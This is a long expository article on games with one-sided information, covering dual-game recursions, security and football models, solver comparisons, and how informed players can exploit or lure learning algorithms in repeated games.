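In the recursion for V, the defender responds after seeing the attacker's next action, so the recursion does not give the defender a strategy. That requires a calculation in which the defender moves first at each step and the attacker responds. De Meyer introduced this "dual game" for repeated games in 1996, and Cardaliaguet extended it to differential games.

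In the dual game, the attacker chooses its own type. The defender keeps a list q with one number per type, where q_i is the cost it aims to impose on an attacker of type i. It tries to minimise its largest shortfall from these aims. Writing V* for this shortfall and g_i for the cost that type i pays at the end, the calculation is

V*(t, x, q) = vex [ min_v max_u V*(t + τ, x + τ f(x, u, v), q − τ l(u, v)) ]

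V*(T, x, q) = max_i (q_i − g_i(x))

After each step, the defender subtracts the costs it has imposed from its aims. It can also randomise between several lists of aims that average to the current one, which is why the recursion contains vex. The list has I free numbers, one more than a belief has, so the defender may need I + 1 actions. To make the strategy optimal in the original game, the defender starts with the costs each type would incur by playing its best response to equilibrium play. As with Blackwell's method, the defender then never has to apply Bayes' rule to the attacker's actions.

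Ghimire and colleagues work through a small turn-based example in which the informed player is tough with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise. It orders beer or quiche, and the opponent then either bullies it or defers. Here the informed player wants a high number:

| | Beer, bullied | Beer, deferred to | Quiche, bullied | Quiche, deferred to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | −2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

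The tough type always orders beer, and the weak type orders it a quarter of the time. An opponent who sees beer therefore believes with probability 2/3 that the player is tough. At that belief the opponent is indifferent between bullying and deferring, so the belief alone does not determine how often the opponent bullies.

The dual calculation starts from the list (3/2, −1), the most that the tough and weak types can get. The opponent's resulting strategy is to bully half the time after beer and always after quiche. The tough type then gets 3/2 from beer and 1 from quiche, and the weak type gets −1 from either, so neither can exceed its limit. The average, 1/3 × 3/2 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/6, is the value of the game.

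### Eleven against eleven

Ghimire and colleagues applied the theorem to a model of American football with 11 players on each side. Every player chooses a two-dimensional acceleration at each of ten time steps. The offence knows which of two plays it is running. In one, the running back pushes straight up the field. In the other, the quarterback throws, and the offence's payoff depends on how far its most advanced player gets. When opponents come close together, the model blends their velocities and weakens their ability to accelerate, so tackles happen gradually. This keeps the motion smooth and lets Isaacs' condition hold.

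If each of the 44 acceleration components could take only ten values, there would be 10^44 joint actions per step and 10^440 paths over ten steps. But with two types, the offence's tree has at most 1,024 paths. The researchers wrote the expected cost as a sum over all these paths and adjusted both sides' strategies by gradient methods, which took 30 minutes on a laptop.

In the solution, the offence moves the same way in both plays for the first half second, and then the plays diverge. The defence either closes in on the ball carrier or stays back to guard against the throw. To check the result, the researchers let each side in turn switch to its best response to the other's strategy. The players' paths changed little, which suggests the strategies are close to an equilibrium, although there is no exact solution to compare them with.

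Ghimire and colleagues compare the half second with a coaching estimate that a play stays unclear for about one second. The comparison is loose because the estimate comes from an article about one college team's deliberately slow option play. The model also leaves out the ball's flight, and a throw is worth the same whether the most advanced player is free or has a defender beside him. The experiment therefore demonstrates the method better than it predicts real tactics.

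### Against general solvers

Ghimire and colleagues returned to Hexner's game, where the exact answer is known, to measure accuracy. They compared their solver, CAMS, which uses the bound on actions, with CFR+, DeepCFR and several others. CFR+ and DeepCFR belong to the family of methods behind strong poker programs.

In a one-step game, the running time of the methods that need a finite list of actions grew with the length of the list, which ranged from 16 to 144 actions, while that of CAMS stayed the same. In a four-step game, CAMS took 17 hours on one graphics processor. JPSPG, which also handles continuous actions, took 24 hours, and DeepCFR took 29 hours with 9 actions and 34 with 16. CAMS came much closer to the exact strategy than either JPSPG or DeepCFR.

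Ghimire and colleagues then added the same structure to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which both players improve by playing many games. With 100 actions, the standard methods PPO and MMD failed to find the equilibrium, while the version that used the bound came close. A third method, R-NaD, did better than PPO and MMD with little tuning, which contradicts an earlier study. The researchers suspect that PPO and MMD do poorly because the equilibrium assigns zero probability to almost every action.

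Part of the gap arises because the researchers scored strategies by their distance from the exact action, which a method limited to a coarse grid may be unable to choose. The comparison still shows how much accuracy such a grid loses in a game about precise movement.

Long games are difficult for CAMS because it learns the value function backwards, one step at a time, and the computation needed to keep the error small can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In ten-step games, its attackers hid their target for 0.60 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 seconds in the exact solution. Correcting the errors on a coarser time grid cut the running time for 16 steps from 46.2 to 17.8 hours. For a single starting position, the method used for football found the exact ten-step equilibrium in five minutes.

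### Solving the game again during play

Five minutes is still too long for a drone that must respond to gusts or an opponent's unexpected moves. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, from May 2026, cuts the time for Hexner's game to under a minute. The method applies to linear-quadratic games, in which the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic.

The method separates what the attacker reveals from how it moves. An outer calculation sets the probability with which each type takes each branch of the tree. These probabilities determine the defender's belief at every node. The Riccati recursion, a standard sequence of matrix calculations that runs backwards from the end, then gives the best movements. The program computes how small changes in the branch probabilities would affect the total cost, adjusts the probabilities and repeats.

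*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* reports a test on a drone that must land at one of two sites while an adversary interferes. Random noise disturbed the adversary's velocity. Re-solving the remaining game took 72 milliseconds per step on average, which allows roughly ten updates a second. Over 1,600 runs, re-solving lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.105 compared with following the original plan. The standard deviation was 0.37, so re-solving often raised the cost in individual runs. The method speeds up only the informed player's calculation, since the dual game makes less use of the linear-quadratic structure.

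### What noise does to the theory

Solving again corrects the drone's course, but the theorem still doesn't apply, because it assumes that the attacker can set the defender's belief exactly. The effect of noise depends on what the defender can see. If random disturbances affect the motion but both players still observe each other's actions, the defender can tell a deliberate move from a gust. *A BSDE approach to stochastic differential games with incomplete information* (2011) treats games of this kind, which have a value that is convex in the belief. This means that the value at an average belief is never higher than the average of the values at the individual beliefs, because telling both players the result of a lottery over beliefs can't help the informed one. *Numerical approximation of the value of a stochastic differential game* (2019) gives a numerical method that converges to this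 value.

If the noise hides the actions themselves, an attacker who wants to reveal nothing may still appear to turn towards one of the targets. Ghimire and colleagues note that their recursion then gives only a lower bound on the attacker's cost, so the actual cost may be higher. They leave a matching upper bound for future work.

The problem is harder still when both sides have noisy measurements. According to *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026), each player must then track the other's belief as well. The paper's method repeatedly recalculates each player's best response to the other, and the description of these beliefs grows with every round. If the players are also unsure of each other's costs or abilities, there is no general closed-form solution.

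A player's secret can also be how a random process will end. De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight*, study two players who watch a quantity X move randomly between 0 and 1. Only one of them knows which end X will reach, as an insider might know where a share price is heading. Either can stop the game, and the informed player then pays the other an amount that rises with X. Each does better if the other stops first.

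If X is going to reach 0, the informed player waits. If X is going to reach 1, the player loses a lot by waiting, but stopping gives up the advantage of letting the opponent stop first. In equilibrium, a player who knows X will reach 1 stops at random, at moments when X is at its highest level so far, and sometimes right at the start. Whenever the player doesn't stop, the opponent becomes more confident that X will reach 0, and so more willing to stop.

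Suppose X is at 0.6. Without any other evidence, the opponent believes that X will reach 1 with probability 0.6. If an informed player who knew this would have stopped by now with probability 1/3, the fact that the game is still going lowers the belief to

(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4) = 1/2

So the opponent learns from both the random path and the informed player's inaction, and stops once X falls below a boundary that depends on the highest level X has reached. De Angelis and colleagues derive formulas for both players' strategies and prove that foresight lowers the informed player's expected payment even in a linear-payoff game that would be trivial if both players had the same information.

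## An informed player against a learning algorithm

The uninformed players in the last few cases used a prior over the possible games to work out an equilibrium. Many learning algorithms instead record what each of their actions has earned, or would have earned, and favour the actions with the best record, without using a prior or computing an equilibrium. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) makes the usual assumption that learners know their own payoffs but need not know their opponent's. Anyone who knows both payoff tables and faces such an algorithm is therefore the informed player in a game with one-sided information.

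### Two kinds of regret

Suppose an attacker strikes A on two nights and B on the next two. The table shows the payoff per night that a strike on each target would have given.

| | Nights 1 and 2 | Nights 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The attacker earned 4. It would have earned 2 by always striking A, 2 by always striking B and 4 by always striking C. External regret, the kind measured in earlier cases, compares the attacker's total with what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight, so here it is zero. Swap regret also counts what the attacker could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Striking C on the nights when it struck B would have raised its total to 6, so its swap regret is 2.

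If u_t(b) is what action b would have earned in round t, and b_t is the action the learner took, then

external regret = max over b of Σ_t [u_t(b) − u_t(b_t)]

swap regret = max over π of Σ_t [u_t(π(b_t)) − u_t(b_t)]

where π is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action. A no-swap-regret algorithm keeps swap regret small compared with the number of rounds, T, which is harder than doing so for external regret.

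Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far), where η sets how fast the algorithm reacts. It belongs to a large class, mean-based algorithms, which almost never choose an action whose total payoff is well below the best action's.

### Teaching an attacker where to strike

In the game with one guard and targets A and B, suppose the guard is at A with probability 0.74 every night. The attacker cannot see this coverage and knows nothing about the defender's losses. The attacker gains an average of 0.78 from a strike on A and 0.74 from a strike on B, so each strike on B adds an average of 0.04 to its regret. If its regret after 10,000 nights is at most 100, it has struck B at most 100/0.04 = 2,500 times. The table gives the lowest average payoff the defender can expect.

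| Coverage of A | Regret of 100 after 10,000 nights | Regret of 1,000 after 1,000,000 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −0.38 | −0.272 |
| 0.70 | −0.32 | −0.302 |

A defender with more time can move closer to 3/4, and its average payoff approaches the Stackelberg value of −1/4. When the two sides played once and the attacker couldn't see the coverage, the defender got only −1/2. In the repeated game, the attacker doesn't need surveillance because it learns about the coverage from experience.

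Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an informed player can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. They assume that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by a mixture of its other actions. The informed player can then adjust its commitment slightly to make the response it wants strictly best for the learner, as the defender did by staying below 3/4. This can fail with several learners, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two in which the informed player gets less than its Stackelberg value.

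The attacker can exploit a learning defender in the same way. Suppose it strikes A with probability 0.49 and B with probability 0.51. The defender loses 1 from any unguarded strike, so it learns to keep the guard at B. The attacker then averages 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 and the defender −0.49. These are close to the 3/2 and −1/2 that resulted from the attacker's best lie about its payoffs.

### Luring the learner and then switching

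The informed player doesn't have to use the same probabilities throughout. In the two-target game, the defender could keep the guard at B for the first quarter of the game and at A for the rest. The attacker gains 3 a round at A during the first quarter, and the total payoff from striking B takes the rest of the game to catch up. A mean-based attacker therefore keeps striking A, even though the guard is now there. The defender loses 1 a round for a quarter of the game, so its average payoff is again −1/4.

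Deng and colleagues prove that no plan can do better in the long run when the learner has only two actions. The only possible swaps are to always use the first action, always use the second, or exchange them. The regret for the exchange is the sum of the other two regrets, so a learner with low external regret also has low swap regret.

With three actions, the informed player can gain by luring the learning algorithm. In this game from Deng and colleagues, the informed player chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first. The number ε is small and positive.

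| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The informed player's Stackelberg value is 0. It wants the learner to choose Right while it plays Bottom, but the learner prefers Mid if the informed player plays Bottom more than half the time.

Suppose the informed player plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. Halfway through, Left has a slightly positive total, Right has 0 and Mid has −T/2. The informed player then switches to Bottom. Left soon falls below 0, while Mid gains 1 a round but needs the entire second half to get back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, and the informed player earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages to about 1 a round over the whole game.

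The learner's external regret is close to zero, because no single action would have earned it more than about 0. But replacing Right with Mid would have gained it T/2, and a no-swap-regret learner would not have missed that gain. Each action such a learner uses must be nearly a best response to the average of the informed player's moves over the rounds in which it uses that action, since otherwise a swap would have helped. The informed player therefore cannot average more than its Stackelberg value over the rounds for any of the learner's actions.

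*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent can exceed its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. Even when the learner has low swap regret, the informed player's advantage can disappear very slowly, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), and games with private types or several stages require stronger conditions. Budgets also require a special algorithm, and *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives one that never overspends and limits any opponent to the budgeted Stackelberg value, plus a total of order √T.

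Luring can work in security games too. Suppose one guard protects A, B and C, and the attacker gains 1 at any unguarded target and nothing at a guarded one. An attack on A hardly matters to the defender. The defender gains 2 if B is attacked while guarded, and loses 1 if B or C is attacked while unguarded. B is the attacker's best choice only if the defender guards it at most a third of the time, so the Stackelberg value is about 0.

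The defender can instead keep the guard at C for the first third of the game, while the attacker strikes A. The defender then divides the guard between A and B, using small shifts in coverage to steer the attacker to B. The attacker doesn't return to C, because C's poor record takes the rest of the game to recover. The guard catches the attacker half the time, which earns the defender 1/2 a round for the last two-thirds of the game, or an average of 1/3 a round over the whole game.

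This example depends on the rewards for catching the attacker. If a guarded strike is worth nothing to either side, the defender cannot benefit in the long run from luring a mean-based attacker, however many targets there are. The attacker's average gain can't fall below the lowest level the guards can hold it to, and under the Stackelberg coverage the attacker already takes that gain where the defender loses least.

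*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) uses a single linear program to compute the most that a player could earn against some no-regret learner. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, this maximum is close to 1, so the lure earns nearly all of it. In other games, only a specially built learner lets its opponent earn the maximum, and mean-based learners allow less.

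### Learners with no guarantee

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who respond to how often the informed player has used each action. One such opponent uses follow-the-leader, which means always picking the action with the best record so far. This rule does not guarantee low regret.

One of their games fits an attacker who can strike A, strike B or stay home. A successful strike gains the attacker 1 and a failed one loses it 1, with the opposite payoffs for the defender. Staying home earns the attacker a tiny amount. The guard simply alternates, starting at A:

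1. With no record yet, the attacker strikes A and the guard catches it.
2. B now has the better record, so the attacker strikes B, where the guard has just moved.
3. The two records are level again, so the attacker stays home while the guard is at A.
4. B again looks better, and the attacker strikes it just as the guard returns.

From then on, the defender catches the attacker every second round and earns about 1/2 per round, although the defender's Stackelberg value is 0. The attacker's external regret is about T/2, because staying home every round would have avoided this loss. A no-regret attacker would also avoid it. This game is almost zero-sum, and Deng and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, low external regret is enough to limit the informed player to its Stackelberg value.

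### Computing the best lure

The Stackelberg strategy for an ordinary payoff table is easy to compute. A lure is a plan for the whole game, in which each move changes the record that determines the learner's later responses.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that even approximating the best plan is hard for an informed player who knows both payoff tables and the learner's exact rule. Unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no fast algorithm can always come within cT of the best plan's total payoff over T rounds, so the shortfall per round does not shrink as the game gets longer. The result covers every deterministic mean-based rule whose tolerance for lagging actions shrinks fast enough, and it holds even if the informed player may randomise in each round.

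The proof uses the problem of choosing as many people as possible so that no two are enemies, the same problem that showed why commitment against many attacker types is hard. The informed player can "activate" or "harvest" each person. The learner has a special action for each person, and the informed player earns 1 only by harvesting a person while the learner plays that person's action.

A preparatory phase lowers the totals of all these actions to −k. Activating a person for 3k/2 rounds raises the total of that person's action to k/2, the highest of any action, so the learner plays it. Harvesting then brings the total back to 0 over k/2 rounds, and the informed player gets a payoff of 1 in almost all of them. But the learner also has an alarm action for each pair of enemies, which starts at −3k/2 and gains 1 in every round in which the informed player activates either of them. Activating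 one enemy raises the alarm's total to 0, which is harmless. Activating the other as well raises it to 3k/2, so the learner plays the alarm and the informed player gains nothing from harvesting. A highly profitable plan therefore reveals a large group in which no two people are enemies.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, had proved a similar result for multiplicative weights alone, using a version of the travelling salesman problem. Their theorem covers only plans that specify a definite action for each round.

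Both theorems concern the worst case, in games whose size grows with T. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easier. In zero-sum games, the informed player can best-respond to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Its total payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret.

Small games are also manageable. The opponents Ahmadi and colleagues study respond only to how often each action has been played, so the planner can ignore the order of past moves. With two actions and 100 rounds, there are 5,151 pairs of counts, but with ten actions there are about 47 trillion combinations. Short repeating patterns are not always enough. Ahmadi and colleagues use prime numbers to construct a game in which the informed player must balance several records exactly before it can earn anything. Preparation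 takes 31 rounds with the primes 2, 3 and 5, and 247 rounds if 7 is added.

### Learners that favour untried actions

Some learners see only the payoff of the action they took. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study one called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. In round t it chooses the action with the highest value of

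average payoff so far + c √(ln t / N)

where N is the number of times it has tried the action. UCB has low regret when each action's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, but an opponent can change them.

The informed player first makes one action pay the learner well, in what the paper calls the honeypot phase. It then switches to a selfish strategy, and the learner keeps choosing the action because of its good record. This is the trap phase. The method requires that the informed player can make the chosen action clearly the learner's best, and that the selfish strategy earns more than the Stackelberg value V while the learner stays with that action. If the honeypot phase lasts τ rounds (including the learner's first trials) and the trap Δ rounds, the condition for a profit is

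Δ(L − V) > τ(V − H)

L is the informed player's payoff per round in the trap, and H is its lowest possible payoff per round in the honeypot phase. The calculation assumes the player returns to its Stackelberg strategy after the trap and earns V in every remaining round.

The researchers compared this method with playing the Stackelberg strategy throughout. Their constructed game has these payoffs, with the informed player's first:

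| | Target action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Selfish | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The totals in the next table are averages over 20 runs of 20,000 rounds for the first two rows and over five runs of 200,000 rounds for the others.

| Game and learner | Informed player's total with deception | Total with the Stackelberg strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Random games, UCB | 2,107 | 9,897 |
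| Security games, UCB | 3,058 | 3,048 |
| Constructed game, UCB | 150,188 | 95,009 |
| Constructed game, UCB that resets after a sudden drop in payoff | 94,482 | 95,009 |
| Constructed game, EXP3 (a no-regret learner) | 172,436 | 89,671 |

The large gains in the constructed game are measured against a weak baseline. The Stackelberg strategy there is to play Selfish with probability 10/11, which should earn 10/11 a round, or about 181,800 in total, but none of the runs reached that. The strategy earned only 95,009 because it makes the learner indifferent, and UCB does not break ties in the informed player's favour. Playing Selfish with probability 0.9 would break the tie and, by the UCB formula, earn about 177,000 without deception.

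The trap against UCB did not produce a net gain either. The informed player gained 1/11 in each of the trap's 3,526 rounds, for a total of about 321. It lost up to 10/11 in each of the first 1,002 rounds, or up to about 911 in total, so the condition for a profit was not met. The informed player also had to stop playing Selfish in time. When it continued after the learner had escaped, its total was only 4,950.

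### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

If the player trying to exploit the learner knows only its own payoffs, it can still try different strategies and watch how the learner responds. Each test is slow, though, because a mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play.

In the two-target game this is only a minor obstacle. Suppose the attacker always strikes the target that is best against the average coverage so far, and the defender uses binary search to find the boundary, which is at 3/4. The defender covers A half the time for 100 rounds, then guards A constantly for 100 rounds to raise the average to 3/4, and for another 200 to raise it to 7/8. The remaining steps get progressively shorter, so all ten trials take about 466 rounds.

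In larger games, the planner may have to test strategies that are far apart. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the learner has cautious actions that do fairly well against many of the planner's actions. To see the learner's best response to a particular action, the planner has to play that action until it makes up most of the history. If it must account for 90% of all rounds, each test makes the history ten times as long, and the twentieth test cannot end before round 10^19. Brown and colleagues prove that against one mean-based learner, the number of rounds the planner needs to approach the Stackelberg value grows exponentially with the number of actions.

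In the same games, the number of rounds needed to steer any no-swap-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome grows only polynomially. These learners are therefore easier to steer, even though they resist luring. Learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game, are also easier to steer because they respond quickly to a change in play.

A planner can search nearby strategies when testing distant ones is impractical. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues look for a local Stackelberg equilibrium, a strategy that no small change can noticeably improve. Their algorithm shifts the average history towards a better strategy until the learner's response changes. It then locates the boundary it has crossed and continues within the known limits. When it can improve no further, it looks for a neighbouring region with a higher payoff and moves there if it finds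 one.

For a fixed accuracy, the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the game, provided the regions have no extremely awkward shapes. But the number grows exponentially as the permitted error ε shrinks, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general. In their example, the planner must pass through a chain of about 1/ε small regions to reach the only local equilibrium. In round t, it can shift the average by only about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows only logarithmically in t. Moving the average a total distance D therefore takes a number of rounds exponential in D.

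A local equilibrium can be much worse than the best commitment in general games, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the payoffs, every local equilibrium of a security game gives the defender its full Stackelberg value. In the two-target game, for instance, a defender who doesn't cover A exactly 3/4 of the time gains by moving slightly closer to 3/4.

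## Two far-sighted players, one of whom does not know the game

In the last case only the informed player planned ahead, and in most methods for discovering an attacker's payoffs only the defender does. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated play in which both players plan ahead but only one knows the game. It proves that the uninformed player cannot always overcome this disadvantage, however long play continues.

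### A game between algorithms

A lottery with known odds draws one game from a list, and the players play it for T rounds. The informed player learns which game was drawn. The uninformed player receives only a signal, which is set to the true game with probability p and is otherwise a fresh draw from the same lottery. With two equally likely games and p = 0.9, the signal is right 95% of the time.

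Before play starts, each player chooses an algorithm, a complete rule that turns the player's signal and everything it has seen so far into probabilities for its next action. A player can use an algorithm to experiment, bluff, punish or learn. Two algorithms are in equilibrium if neither player can raise its long-run average payoff by changing only its own algorithm.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare each player's payoff with its Stackelberg value, averaged over the lottery. In the game with one guard and targets A and B, the Stackelberg value is −1/4 for the defender and 3/2 for the attacker. The attacker nearly reached 3/2 in the last case by keeping the guard at B. No equilibrium can give both players their Stackelberg values, because the two payoffs cannot occur together.

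For every lottery over games, there is an equilibrium that gives the informed player its Stackelberg value in each game, up to an error that vanishes as the number of rounds T grows. The informed player plays its best commitment in every round, and the uninformed player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, which needs only that player's own payoffs. Neither gains by switching, because the algorithm finds the best response to the informed player's fixed mixed strategy, and the informed player cannot average more than its Stackelberg value against such an algorithm.

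As before, the informed player shifts slightly away from its exact commitment to avoid a tie. With standard algorithms, the best size for this shift is about T^(−1/4), which leaves a total shortfall of the order of T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall is 0.1 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 a round over 100 million.

### Two games that look alike to one player

The uninformed player has no such assurance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a lottery for which no equilibrium gives it its average Stackelberg value. The lottery has two equally likely games. When the uninformed player's signal is worthless, the payoffs are as follows, with the informed player choosing the row and its payoff listed first:

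| | Game 1, Left | Game 1, Right | Game 2, Left | Game 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

The uninformed player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it cannot tell the games apart by looking at what it earns.

If the uninformed player knew the game, it would choose Left in Game 1, where its opponent always prefers Top, and get 1. In Game 2 it would commit to Right and get 2, because the opponent would then choose Bottom to get 0.1 instead of 0. Its average Stackelberg value is therefore 1.5.

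Now suppose some equilibrium gave the uninformed player this average of 1.5. In Game 1, Top always gives the informed player 16 and Bottom gives at most 2, so the informed player must play Top in almost every round. The uninformed player then gets at most 1 in Game 1, and it can never get more than 2 in Game 2. To average 1.5 it needs both maximums, so the players must choose Top and Left in almost every round of Game 1, and Bottom and Right in almost every round of Game 2.

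But the informed player would then get only 0.1 a round in Game 2. If it played there as it does in Game 1, the uninformed player could not tell the difference and would respond with Left, which would give the informed player 1 a round. The informed player would therefore switch to an algorithm that always plays as if the game were Game 1, so the original pair of algorithms was not an equilibrium.

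By the same argument, the uninformed player can average at most 1, a third less than its Stackelberg value. It could make imitation less attractive by sometimes playing Right in Game 1. But each such round lowers its payoff by 33, while each extra round of Bottom and Right that it could obtain in Game 2 adds only 1.

For any signal accuracy p below 1, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can adjust the payoffs so that the uninformed player still falls short. In Game 2, the informed player can act as if the game were Game 1, but it cannot change its opponent's signal. If that signal is right 95% of the time, it points to Game 2 nineteen times as often as it would in Game 1. The proof therefore makes the stakes nineteen times larger, replacing 16 with 304 and −32 with −608. A 5% risk of losing 608 is an average loss of about 30, far more than the 2 that the uninformed player could gain by trusting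 its signal and playing Right. The theorem holds for any informational disadvantage, but a smaller disadvantage requires more extreme payoffs.

### Learning the game without being able to use it

The uninformed player may fall short because it never learns the game from play, or it may learn the game perfectly and still be unable to benefit from knowing it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show the second case by adding a near-copy of Top and a near-copy of Left to the example. The informed player earns very slightly more from Top than from its copy in Game 1, and very slightly less in Game 2. The uninformed player's best response to Top differs from its best response to the copy.

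In the equilibrium where the informed player uses its best commitment, it plays Top in Game 1 and the copy in Game 2. The uninformed player can eventually identify the game from its own best response, but the informed player reveals the game only because doing so does it no harm. If the uninformed player used this knowledge to play Right in Game 2, the informed player would give up the tiny extra payoff and play Top in both games.

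Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the uninformed player can get its full Stackelberg value in an equilibrium if it has an outside source of information, with signals that become almost perfectly accurate whatever either player does. In the example, it plays Left or Right according to the signals, and the opponent, who cannot stop them, learns to choose Bottom in Game 2. An informant could be worth more to a defender than years of watching attacks, even if both eventually revealed the same facts.

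### Why earlier results were more hopeful

Letchford, Blum, Balcan and their colleagues proved that an uninformed leader can reach its Stackelberg value by trying strategies and watching the responses. In the example, one trial would be enough against a short-sighted opponent, because the opponent would respond to Right with Top in Game 1 and Bottom in Game 2.

A far-sighted opponent responds with Top in both games. In Game 2 this lowers its payoff by 0.1 in the trial round and raises it by 0.9 in every later round, because the uninformed player then chooses Left. The opponent pretends for only one round, since it would respond to Left with Top even without pretending.

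The two sets of results are consistent. The earlier ones pair a learning algorithm with an opponent who could do better by changing its behaviour, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the learner's success in those models depends on the opponent not planning ahead.

*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about learning rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs and lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game that has a pure one. In the following example, Rowena chooses the row and her payoff is listed first. Colin's payoffs are again the same in both games.

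| | Game 1, Left | Game 1, Right | Game 2, Left | Game 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 16, 12 | 13, 13 | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Down | 17, 7 | 14, 6 | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

If both players use such a rule, they play Down and Left in Game 1 and Up and Right in Game 2, where Rowena gets 13. But if Rowena behaves in Game 2 as she would in Game 1, Colin's rule leads him to play Left and she gets 15. She therefore has no reason to use the same kind of rule as Colin. She doesn't need to know his payoffs at the start. Schipper proves that if Colin's rule is fixed and depends on a limited number of past rounds, an opponent with a longer memory can infer his payoffs from his behaviour and then exploit them.

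Even when the opponent can choose any algorithm, every no-swap-regret algorithm is part of some equilibrium in every game, one in which the opponent plays close to its own best commitment. But both players can use no-swap-regret algorithms in equilibrium only if the underlying game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Weaker guarantees are not always enough. In at least one game, no equilibrium includes the no-regret algorithm EXP3.

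All these results concern long-run averages, which a finite period of learning does not affect. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), by contrast, only the learning period matters. Two firms choose how fast their pricing software learns, and prices end up at the competitive level whatever they choose. Each firm therefore picks the learning rate that maximizes its discounted profit while prices adjust, given the other firm's rate.

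### When neither side is fully informed

A player who starts with better information can end up worse off if its opponent learns faster. In the games with 304 and −608, for example, the column player might have a signal that is right 95% of the time while the row player has none. If the row player chooses Top once, it gets 304 in Game 1 and at most 1 in Game 2, so it then knows the game for certain. The column player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it learns nothing new from them.

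From the next round on, the row player is fully informed and the column player is not, so the column player cannot get its Stackelberg value in any equilibrium, even though it began with the better signal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that for any two imperfect signals, and for either player, there is a lottery under which every equilibrium leaves that player below its Stackelberg value. A player who knows the game from the start cannot be overtaken in this way, because there is nothing further to learn.

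The theorems don't account for computing time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that players might find it hard even to check whether two algorithms are in equilibrium.

### What endless play allows

Economists had already studied equilibria between long-run strategies when the uninformed player knows its own payoffs. Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives a single value for each zero-sum game with one informed player, but a repeated game usually has many equilibrium payoffs when the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

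If both players know everything, the folk theorem describes these payoffs. The players can achieve any average of the entries in the payoff table that gives each at least the amount the other could hold it to. They follow an agreed schedule of actions, and if one of them departs from it, the other punishes that player from then on. In the two-target game, the attacker can secure 3/4 and the defender −1/2. In one such schedule, the attacker always strikes A and the guard stands there in three rounds out of four, which gives the attacker 3/4 and the defender −1/4.

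Shalev extended this result to an informed player with several possible types. In equilibrium each type k has its own schedule, which gives it an average payoff a_k, and the schedules meet three conditions:

- The uninformed player gets at least its maximin payoff against every type.
- No type would get more by following another type's schedule.
- The uninformed player has one punishment that holds every type k to at most a_k.

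The punishment has to work against all types at once, because a player who breaks the schedule may also have lied about its type. By Blackwell's theorem, such a punishment exists if, for every list of non-negative weights q_k that add up to 1,

Σ_k q_k a_k ≥ v(q)

where v(q) is the informed player's value in the zero-sum game whose payoffs are the weighted average of the types' payoffs.

Every equilibrium payoff can arise from play in which the informed player reveals its type at the start. The informed player encodes its type in its first few actions, which takes three rounds for four types, and then both players follow the schedule. The uninformed player therefore learns the game almost at once, but the condition against imitation limits how it can use this knowledge. The same condition ruled out a payoff of 1.5 in the game with Top and Bottom.

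### Sowing doubt

The informed player may gain if its opponent is unsure of its type. In *Sowing Doubt Optimally in Two-Person Repeated Games*, Israeli (1999) lets this player add false types to the opponent's prior and finds which ones would most increase the lowest payoff it could get in any equilibrium. The best choice is a single type whose payoffs are exactly opposite to the opponent's, which makes the opponent think that the game might be zero-sum. Giving this type any probability above zero has the same effect.

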